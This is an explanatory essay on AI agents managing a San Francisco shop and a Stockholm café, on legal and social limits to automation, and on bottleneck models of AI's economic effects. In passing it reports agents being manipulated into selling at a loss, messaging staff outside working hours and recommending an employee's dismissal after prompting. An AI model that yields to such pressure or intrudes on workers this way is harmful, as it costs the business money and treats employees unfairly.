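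Both sales were difficult mainly because Andon had involved the agent in checkout, where it wasn't needed. The employee could see the candle and the mugs, and could have sold them in a minute with an ordinary till. A business that wanted to save money with an agent would probably leave the till to the employee and give the agent the ordering and accounts.

The shop has lost money. ОНТ's *ИИ-модель Claude впервые уволила человека в ходе эксперимента* (2026), a Belarusian summary of reporting by TIME, says that its balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200 in five months. Part of that drop would have paid for opening the shop. The screen that KQED photographed also showed $26,247.21. If that is the remaining balance, the shop has been losing about $10,000 a month since August.

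### The late employee

In August, Andon announced that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. As far as the company knew, no AI manager had fired a person before. The staff handbook, which Luna had written, said that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and that repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna had given the employee some warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the handbook and didn't apply the policy.

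Andon's staff eventually stepped in and asked Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its rules and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna still proposed only a formal warning at first, then recommended dismissal after an Andon employee told it about the earlier warnings and prompted it further. People at Andon reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna had suggested that a person break the news in a conversation, as Pirate Wires (2026) reports.

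Saying that an AI fired somebody overstates Luna's role. Luna wrote the policy and made the final recommendation, but Andon's staff noticed a problem, reminded Luna of the policy, supplied missing facts, approved the decision and told the employee. Asking whether someone is really the right fit also suggests what the answer should be.

Andon later replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. If the replays included the same prompts, they show only that a strong model will act on a clear record when somebody shows it one, not that it would notice by itself that an employee was late for most shifts. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, said a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier.

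### Andon Café

Andon's café in Stockholm opened on April 18, 2026, with an agent called Mona in charge and human baristas making the coffee. Reports put its starting budget at between $21,000 and $28,000. Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini, did well at setting up the business, which mostly meant filling in forms and writing to companies. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained permits for outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and opened accounts with wholesalers. Business Today (2026) adds that it applied for the food permits, chose the coffee beans and set the prices.

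The daily ordering went badly. In the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of how the baristas displayed such purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Mona also ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. On some days it bought far too much bread, and on others it missed the order deadline, so the café had no sandwiches to sell.

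By mid-May, the café had taken in $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of its budget. In June, Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reported that only 18,486 of the original 300,000 kronor were left. That count began on March 15, a month before the café opened, so it includes setup costs.

By then, Andon had switched Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the café. Mona now supervised the staff more closely but didn't do its own part of the work reliably. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista, noticed that Mona, which had been relaxed and slow to push under Gemini, now checked the stock down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. But when the Nextgov/FCW reporter asked for a cinnamon bun, there weren't any, because Mona hadn't ordered them. Most of the menu was also unavailable that day.

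Mona had a similar but smaller problem than the one with the freezer. Grzelczak wanted a proper fridge for the sandwiches. Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate instead, and the sandwiches went bad before they sold. When Grzelczak pointed this out, Mona agreed that the staff should stop making them in advance. An agent can evidently compare prices and respond to a complaint, but this one needed someone in the kitchen to find out that the cheaper option didn't work.

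In November, the café was still open and losing money. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days the cost of running the AI model matched or exceeded revenue. A human manager's wages would probably have exceeded the day's revenue too, but with so few customers, even a manager who cost only as much as the model would be too expensive.

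### Which failures did newer models reduce?

Some of the mistakes concern the physical world. Besides the eggs, Mona scheduled a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. A person who managed the café by email without ever visiting might have made the same mistake with the delivery, but would almost certainly have asked about the stove before ordering 120 eggs. Language models are trained on plenty of text about eggs and stoves, so Mona probably had the general knowledge but failed to connect it with this kitchen's equipment. There is little sign that GPT-5.5 solved this problem, although it isn't clear which of the two models arranged the delivery.

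Memory problems caused the most trouble. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Hanna Petersson, who works on the café for Andon, thinks Mona bought so many supplies because its earlier orders had dropped out of that window. Mona also booked an event for 150 people and forgot to tell the staff. Ordinary software can prevent some of this. A stock list that updates with every delivery would show that the café already has 3,000 gloves. Claudius, similarly, did better once it could see what it had paid for each item. But Luna's handbook still existed, and Luna could find it when asked, so storing information isn't enough if the agent doesn't recognize when to look it up.

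That is partly a problem of initiative. Luna chose the stock and hired the staff, and it writes in the Andon Market post *On Running a Real Business* that it makes most of its daily decisions without human input. The Next Web's claim that every important decision by Luna has followed a human prompt therefore seems too strong. But Luna acted on its own mainly where the next step was obvious, such as filling empty shelves before an opening. A manager has no such obvious cue to add up an employee's late arrivals. GPT-5.5 took more initiative than Gemini at the café, though it often used that initiative to question the baristas.

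Agents remained gullible throughout Project Vend, even as other things improved. Andon Market and the café provide little evidence about this weakness, because hardly anyone seems to have tried to cheat the agents there. An agent that ran a busy shop for years would surely meet people who tried. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful causes the weakness, by making them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, greater general intelligence might not fix it, but different training could.

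Commercial judgement has improved the most. Claudius went from selling metal cubes at a loss to making a profit on most of what it sold. But an office vending machine has steady customers and requires very few decisions. A shop manager also has to work out what passers-by might want, and neither Luna nor Mona has done that well. Luna stocked several books about AI, including one about how it might end badly, and the title of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) suggests that Luna also overstocked candles.

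### Would a human manager have made a profit?

The losses are weaker evidence against the agents than they appear. Many new shops and cafés lose money in their first months under human owners, and nobody ran a similar shop with the same budget and a human manager for comparison. Andon chose both premises and signed the leases, so the agents couldn't look for a cheaper or busier location. A good human manager might also have lost money there, though more slowly.

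Publicity distorts the results in both directions. Some people presumably came because an AI ran the place, which would have raised sales early on. After two weeks, the café seemed to be doing well, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) describes a visitor who found no customers at Andon Market in September. Fading novelty might explain some of this decline, but people might also have had no reason to visit the shop twice.

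Andon also benefits from attention whether its agents do well or badly. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the store has no clear purpose except to market the company. Exploding eggs are more newsworthy than a correct invoice, so the known mistakes are probably a biased sample. According to Luna, it makes dozens of decisions a day, which would be thousands since the opening, but nobody has published what share of them were good.

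Andon takes a more favourable view. It says it never expected the store to make a profit, and that it runs such businesses to find out how agents fail and what ethical questions arise when they employ people. The café's staff hoped that the early losses came mainly from setup costs. A few years ago, no software could have opened a shop. Luna and Mona dealt with suppliers, officials and applicants, most of whom had no particular reason to make things easy for them. This is a harder test of coordination than dealing with a simulated customer who provides their order number.

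But set-up costs don't easily explain the low sales in November, months after the café opened. The agents also had a good deal of help. Someone from Andon lives near the café and looks after its till and technical equipment, and NBC News found that the San Francisco store needed a lot of human work too. A business that copied the arrangement would have to pay for that help.

### Hiring hands

An AI agent can pay people to do physical work that it can't do itself. Luna and Mona did this through ordinary websites meant for human employers. An artist painted Luna's mural, and the baristas have been making coffee since April. These are clear cases of an agent finding, choosing and instructing people for physical jobs, although Andon was the legal employer.

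Other marketplaces are designed for agents. On RentAHuman, people list their skills, location and price, and an agent can book them for errands such as collecting a parcel or photographing a building. Registrations are a poor measure of real use, because people who register may never get a job. Better evidence would be how many errands agents have paid for as part of a real business, excluding publicity stunts and tests by curious developers, and how often the same customers return.

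Errands like these suit an agent best when the result is easy to check. Before buying the restaurant's freezer, an agent could pay a stranger to measure the back door and send a photo of the tape measure against the frame. Having a stranger install the freezer would be much riskier, because a photo can't show whether the drain hose has a kink. The landlord also might not give the key to someone booked through a website an hour earlier. Hiring people this way automates some of a manager's work, but a person still has to travel, do the physical task and be paid.

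### Working for an agent

Andon protects its employees from the worst consequences of the experiment. According to Fortune (2026), it formally employs everyone who works in the San Francisco store, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. It also says it would overrule an illegal or unethical decision by the AI. The workers' experience has been fairly good so far. An employee at Andon Market told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, partly because his manager was "a damn near non-entity". At the café, Grzelczak says Mona usually sides with the staff on small matters.

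Even so, these two small workplaces had several problems that would be more serious without such protection. Mona often messaged baristas outside working hours, according to PC Gamer. An agent doesn't get tired or go home, so it can message staff at any hour unless someone programs limits. It can also watch a camera all day, which no human shop manager has time to do. Applicants who don't know they are talking to an AI also can't decide whether they want to work for one.

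An AI manager's forgetfulness can also be unfair to workers. For weeks, Luna did not apply the consequences in its own handbook when the employee arrived late, then recommended dismissal once somebody reminded it of the rules. Workers who see a rule go unenforced may reasonably conclude that it no longer applies. An AI manager might also forget a promised day off, or the reason an employee gave for being late.

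The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires wasn't particularly bothered by his colleague's dismissal, but he worried that Luna wasn't making any money. If an ordinary company relied on an agent that bought the wrong stock and ran out of bread, the business could fail and its workers could lose their jobs, even if the agent never fired anyone.

Lukas Petersson is more concerned about agents that manage too well. He says developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and that people may not want to live in a world where such models can fire them. Luna was more lenient than a typical manager, but an owner who wanted a stricter manager could change its instructions in a minute. The same change could reach every shop in a chain. Andon's staff had time to read one late employee's record, but a company with 10,000 employees would be tempted to approve an agent's recommendations without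 reading them.

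## Which tasks stay with people for legal or social reasons?

Luna could recommend dismissing an employee, but Andon Labs had to be the employer because an AI system, however capable, can't be a party to an employment contract.

Legal and social limits would keep some tasks with people even if a machine could do them perfectly for almost no money. The machine still couldn't replace a certified technician where the law requires one, and some diners with a complaint would still ask for a human manager. If a business would hand a task to such a machine at once, only ability or cost is keeping that task with people now.

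### Contracts, licences and employment

Only a legal person can own property, owe money or go to court. Companies count as legal persons, but AI systems don't. An agent can still do nearly all the work of making a contract. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that almost every state has adopted, allows software to make a contract that binds the business using the software, even if nobody reads the terms. Similarly, the café had to pay for the gloves that Mona ordered.

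Licences are a bigger obstacle. A business can hold a food permit, so Mona could fill in the application and leave the permit in the café's name. But a licence to practise medicine goes to an individual who has a degree, has passed exams and can lose the licence for misconduct. An agent may draft a prescription, but a licensed person normally has to issue it.

Lawmakers can change who qualifies for a licence. Driving licences also go to individuals, but California gives permits for driverless cars to the company that operates them. The state could therefore bar Waymo from its freeways even though the cars have no driver to punish.

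### What human oversight requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices and machinery. Both the companies that provide these systems and those that use them have duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*.

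Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to stop it. Article 26 requires the business using the system to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

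Article 14 requires some human supervision of high-risk systems, but it doesn't require a person to do the task or, except in some uses of biometric identification, to confirm each result. An agent that monitors baristas in Stockholm and recommends whom to dismiss would probably count as high-risk, but one trained person could oversee the agents in several cafés.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force that July postponed them to December 2, 2027, for uses such as employment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the EU's standards bodies twice missed their deadline for the technical standards that companies need, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one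 standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time.

### Who pays when an agent is wrong?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. Another page on the same site ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt flew and applied within the 90 days but did not get a refund.

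In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

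The case is a weak precedent. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, isn't a court, but still concludes that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email sent to a legal mailing list five days after the ruling, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. It was also an easy case, because Moffatt had reasonably believed a plain statement. Someone who had pressured Claudius into selling a metal cube at a loss might find it harder to enforce the sale.

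The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also makes companies responsible for physical harm caused by defective software. It covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product, so injured people can claim compensation from the maker without proving that it was careless. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses like Moffatt's.

This sort of liability adds to a business's costs but doesn't forbid it from using AI. If a chatbot gives one customer in 1,000 a wrong answer that costs the company $650, liability adds an average of 65 cents to each conversation, which is probably much less than an employee's time would cost. But if one treatment decision in 10,000 led to a $1 million claim, liability would add an average of $100 to each decision. Employers usually have to pay for their employees' mistakes too, so the relevant figure is the difference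 between the cost of the AI's mistakes and the cost of the employees'. Insurers can estimate that difference only once there is a long record of the AI doing the work.

### When people want a person

Sometimes customers are paying partly for a person's involvement. A dying patient may want company more than information. An apology means more if it took effort to write, and cooks who come in early for their manager expect the manager to remember it. People may also want advice from someone who has something to lose if the advice is bad.

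Experiments can separate a preference for people from doubts about quality by keeping the service the same and changing only who people believe provides it. In *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), more than 6,200 customers of a financial company got a sales call from either a chatbot or a person. Chatbots that didn't say they were chatbots sold as much as experienced sales staff, but disclosing it at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), business students could sign up for a free stress assessment. About 40% did so when they expected a person to do the assessment, compared with 26% when they expected a computer.

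Both experiments predate ChatGPT, and people may have become more used to dealing with AI. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a more recent survey, in which Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations. With AI as it was in 2025, the participants supported automating 30% of the occupations. When the researchers asked them to imagine AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people, that rose to 58%. A small group of occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, stayed off-limits however good the AI was. Nearly everyone, 94% to 96%, accepted AI as a tool to support human workers, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*

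Respondents face no consequences for these answers, which are about what society should allow and may differ from what the same people would choose for themselves. Some of the disapproval also looks rather shallow. In the ratings in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), letting AI make hiring decisions without human review was slightly less acceptable than being constantly rude to a voice assistant. AI medical advice without a professional involved was rated only slightly more acceptable than either.

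Workers also care about how using AI makes them look. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Good feedback from an evaluator could win them a longer contract. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did the job worse. A company can therefore buy a system that works and still find employees doing the task by hand because they want to look competent.

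### When people prefer the machine

People often choose a machine when it is more convenient, regardless of what they say in surveys. Many people ride in Waymo's driverless taxis, for example. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 12% more likely to get a job offer.

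Human recruiters still made the decision in every case, so this may not contradict the low ratings for AI in hiring. Perhaps applicants don't mind talking to a machine as long as a person judges them. Some may also have wanted to get the interview over with sooner.

Talking to a machine can also be less embarrassing than talking to a person. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from a character on a screen. Those who believed the character was fully automated were less afraid to disclose personal information, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was controlling it. So although some patients value a human presence, it can make others hold back. A patient who has stopped taking a drug might admit it more readily to a chatbot than to the doctor who prescribed it.

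### A clinic after the diagnosis

Medicine combines all of these limits, and AI has become very good at one part of it, diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The main test used 304 unusually difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, explains how the test works. The physician or AI decides what to ask, which medical tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis, while a separate language model holds the case file and releases only the information requested. MAI-DxO simulates a panel of experts who work through the case together, as Lapid (2026) reports in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*.

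MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases, while general physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. Each physician worked alone, though in practice they would refer a baffling patient to a specialist, and the study did not compare the system with teams of specialists. The system's lead on typical emergency cases is harder to explain this way.

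These results make it less clear that human oversight helps. Suppose the system diagnoses 100 difficult cases, getting 83 right and 17 wrong, and a physician reviews them. If the physician corrects half of the errors but also overrules one in ten of the correct diagnoses, accuracy barely improves. If the physician always trusted their own judgement over the system's, accuracy would be much worse. Oversight helps only if the physician can tell which diagnoses are wrong, perhaps by noticing something about the patient that isn't in the file.

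When someone in the simulation asked for an abdominal examination, the findings came back as text. With a real patient, somebody has to press on the abdomen and feel whether the muscles tighten. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI model that beat physicians at emergency-room diagnosis in another 2026 study also didn't process images, sounds or nonverbal cues.

If the diagnosis is appendicitis, the patient must then agree to an operation. The clinician normally has a duty to make sure that the patient understands and agrees, even though an AI could explain the risks and alternatives and would have more time for questions than most surgeons. The operation itself requires a licence as well as skilled hands, so there is both a legal and a physical barrier to automating it. If the patient feels a little better and wants to go home, persuading them to stay may take someone they trust, such as a nurse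 they met an hour ago or a daughter on the phone.

Someone has to answer for the result after a task is done. Compensation doesn't require a human doctor, because a hospital or software company can pay it. But a regulator can also end a negligent doctor's career, and there is no equivalent penalty for software. It is hard to predict whether patients will still care about this difference once the software makes fewer mistakes.

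Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its assessments with those of physicians. The company hasn't given a start date. The simulations didn't measure treatment or whether patients got better.

### Will these barriers last?

The main reason to think these barriers will fade is that many objections to AI are really doubts about how well it works. In Friis and Riley's survey, support for automation nearly doubled when people imagined a better and cheaper machine. Laws can also loosen as the technology improves, as they did when driverless cars received permits. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor. If the system is as safe as doctors at this, other states will find it harder to justify the cost of requiring an appointment.

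But professions have a strong interest in defending their licences, and public opinion can turn against AI as well as towards it. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, one of the jobs that Friis and Riley's participants refused to hand over to AI however well it performed. The EU has postponed its oversight rules but hasn't dropped them. As machine service gets cheaper, human attention may also become more of a luxury that some people pay extra for, like handmade furniture.

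The legal barriers seem more likely to shrink than to disappear. A law that requires a doctor's signature keeps a doctor involved, but it doesn't specify how much of the work the doctor must do before signing. The most durable barriers are probably in work like childcare and ministry, where a person's presence is much of the service. As machines improve, parents might become more willing to leave a child with one for an hour but still not want it to raise the child.

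## How much do the remaining human tasks hold back automation?

People may keep only a few of the tasks in a job, but those tasks can still determine how fast all the others get done. A bottleneck task is one that nobody can skip, so it limits the output of the whole process.

### The bottleneck formula

Suppose replacing a restaurant's freezer takes ten hours of work, eight at a computer and two moving the old and new freezers. If an agent does the computer work 100 times faster, that part takes about five minutes. The moving still takes two hours, so the whole job is only about 4.8 times faster.

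More generally, let s be the share of the original time that a machine takes over, and k the factor by which it speeds up that share. If the job used to take one unit of time, the human part still takes 1 − s and the automated part takes s/k. Total speed therefore rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

With s = 0.8 and k = 100, the speedup is 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. An infinitely fast agent would raise it only to 5. But if machines also took over half of the moving, at the same speed, the job would run about 9.2 times faster. Once machines are fast, giving them more tasks helps far more than speeding them up further. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law.

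The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another, that all of them are still necessary, and that the human ones take as long as before. But automation often adds human work. If the manager spends an hour checking the agent's order, the speed-up falls to about 3.2. The formula also leaves out waiting time. If the landlord takes three days to reply, a faster agent barely changes the delivery date.

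A business can get around the limit that human tasks set by doing them in parallel. A supplier with ten vans can install ten freezers at once, although it needs more fitters. A business can also remove a human task, for example by recording the width of each customer's door so that nobody has to measure it again.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models another kind of redesign, in which a firm groups the steps that AI does into unbroken chains. If people and AI alternate, someone has to hand over and check the work at every switch, whereas a chain may need only one check at the end. The firm can therefore benefit from giving AI a step that a person would do better. A small improvement in AI can also bring a large gain if it lets the firm join two chains.

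### Three economic models

Baumol's cost disease applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol divided the economy into two sectors. In one, such as manufacturing, output per hour grows at a rate r. In the other it stays the same, often because the labour is itself what the customer pays for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of work, and nobody wants the players to hurry. Workers can change sectors, so wages rise at the rate r in both. The labour cost of one unit of output after t years is the wage divided by output per hour:

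growing sector: We^(rt) / be^(rt) = W/b

constant sector: We^(rt) / a

where W is the starting wage, and b and a are the sectors' starting output per hour. The cost stays flat in the first sector and rises without limit in the second. If r is 2% a year, a concert costs about 2.7 times as much after 50 years, compared with manufactured goods.

Customers may respond by buying less, and Baumol thought restaurants serving true haute cuisine might survive only as a luxury. If people instead keep buying the two kinds of output in the same proportion, more and more workers move into the sector where productivity stays constant, and economic growth slows towards zero. In *Beware arguments from cost disease*, Coey (2025) replies that many industries could still change radically and living standards could still rise a lot. People can afford the more expensive concerts because so much else has become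 cheap. Coey thinks the main question is how much AI will raise productivity in each sector, which can't be answered with Baumol's model.

Michael Kremer's model is about quality instead of cost. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Making a product takes n tasks, and a worker of quality q preserves, on average, a share q of its value. Leaving out capital, expected output is

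n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker if everyone does their task perfectly. The qualities multiply, like the success rates of a robot clearing a table in 20 steps. Kremer assumes that a firm can't make up for low quality with quantity, for example by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones.

Better work on one task therefore makes good work on the others more valuable. If ten workers each preserve 90% of a product's value, 35% of that value remains at the end. Raising one worker's quality to 95% adds about two percentage points. But if machines do the other nine tasks perfectly, the same improvement by the remaining worker adds five points. Quality is also worth more at the end of a process, where a mistake ruins more finished work. A fitter who drops the freezer wastes all the work that went into finding, buying and delivering it.

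Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combine automation with Baumol's cost disease. In their model, the economy's output Y depends on many tasks that substitute poorly for each other:

Y = A × (average of Xᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

Here Xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and A is overall productivity. Because ρ is negative, plenty of one task can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Suppose machines do a share β of the tasks in unlimited amounts, and people divide their labour L equally among the rest. The equation then reduces to

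Y = A × L × (1 − β)^(1/ρ − 1)

If ρ is extremely negative, tasks don't substitute for each other at all, and automating 80% of them raises output at most fivefold, as in the bottleneck formula. If ρ is −1, the limit is 25-fold, because more of what the machines produce can partly substitute for what people produce. Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* gives the real example of a desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s but doesn't make its user 100 million times more productive.

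Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure this effect in US history. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth in private business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already used. The figure is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms automated each year. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links of this kind are the main reason economists expect much less growth from AI than its developers do.

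### If machines do every essential task

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. In his model, some work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand or become extremely valuable for the economy to keep growing. Machines eventually do all of this bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people would otherwise limit the rest of the economy. The economy can grow without expanding supplementary work, which might include hospitality, so people may keep some of it, such as fitting restaurant freezers, long after machines take over the bottleneck work.

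If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. People add to what machines produce but no longer limit it. Each worker earns the value of the computing power they save. Since Q keeps growing and H doesn't, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

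Restrepo argues that total wages still wouldn't fall below their level before AI. If they did, workers could form a separate economy without AI and produce as much as before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if workers have to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, such as land. Some workers could lose a great deal even if the total rises.

Restrepo's model assumes that machines will eventually do all essential work, so it can't show that they will. It assumes that computers can control whatever machinery physical work requires, and that enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and he doubts that people would insist on a human one, though many people in Friis and Riley's survey probably would. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes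 the assumption about physical work. In its version, people remain necessary if no amount of computing power can automate at least one essential physical task. If computing power is limited, people also remain necessary when automating such a task would take a very large amount of it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking agents' work is the lasting bottleneck. If firms add agents faster than people can verify their work, the economy fills up with output that only looks useful. Today's agents already cause this problem, as the freelance projects showed. The bottleneck may not last in Restrepo's economy, where AI can do all work, presumably including the checking, unless people refuse to trust it.

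### More code, few more releases

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has greatly sped up some stages of the work and GitHub records the results of each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2026, each matched with a developer who had been similarly active a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

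| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to later stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Their estimate of how well extra code can replace this human effort corresponds to a ρ of −3, or hardly at all. In their model, even unlimited code raises the output of the next stage by a factor of at most

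(1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

where θ is the percentage by which that stage's output rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, the limit is a gain of only 26%. It is so low because the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed. The bottleneck formula, by contrast, assumes that people can spend the time they save on the next job. Real developers can shift some of their time to reviewing, so the true limit is probably higher.

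The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of output, since a team that releases once a month may put more into each release. The study couldn't measure quality directly, and it left out software that companies make for their own use. But a second dataset supports its findings. Developers published more new apps in three of four large marketplaces from mid-2025, with little change in the fourth, yet total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people take time to find them.

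### Adoption and jobs

Across the economy, the effects of AI are harder to measure. A quarter of US businesses now use it, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share at 17% to 20% between December and May. Earlier figures aren't comparable because the survey asked only about AI in producing goods or services until November 2025, when it began asking about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of businesses that use AI used it in three or fewer functions.

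The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. It also estimates that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. The difference between these numbers isn't AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoffs leave out positions that companies didn't fill, and the construction figure is an estimate of extra work that ends when the buildings are finished. The construction boom is still a sign of a bottleneck, because AI runs on chips in buildings that people have to wire, plumb and cool. Demand for AI has therefore raised demand for physical work that AI can't do.

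### Other reasons for slow effects

Besides human bottlenecks, cost may also explain why AI has had such modest effects. A machine that can do a task may still cost more than the worker, as most humanoids do. Adoption is also recent, and firms may need years to reorganise. Goldman's economists expect job losses to grow after 2027. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that routine jobs such as clerk and machine operator disappeared mostly in recessions, and the US hasn't had one since AI agents became useful. The same article quotes the writer Richard Hanania, who suspects that managers also keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having people to boss around.

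Poor measurement may hide some of the effects. For example, AI may not raise a firm's profit if competition forces the firm to pass its savings on to customers. Demand can also be weak. A restaurant that can design ten menus a day doesn't sell more dinners, and the unused apps may be similar.

These explanations predict different things. If people are the bottleneck, work should pile up, with code waiting for review and freezers sitting in the warehouse until a fitter is free. If demand is weak, reviewers and fitters should have time to spare. If adoption is too recent, the effects should be largest in firms that have used AI longest. The coding study partly rules out cost and late adoption, because its developers were already using the tools and producing far more code. But it can't show whether releases lagged because nobody had time to review the code or because nobody wanted more releases.

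### What happens to wages

Kremer's model suggests that people who do the remaining tasks could earn more, because the value of the machines' work depends on theirs. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) reach a similar conclusion for workers who can spend the time they save on the remaining tasks. They also argue that exposure studies overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other, because these studies add up tasks as if they were independent.

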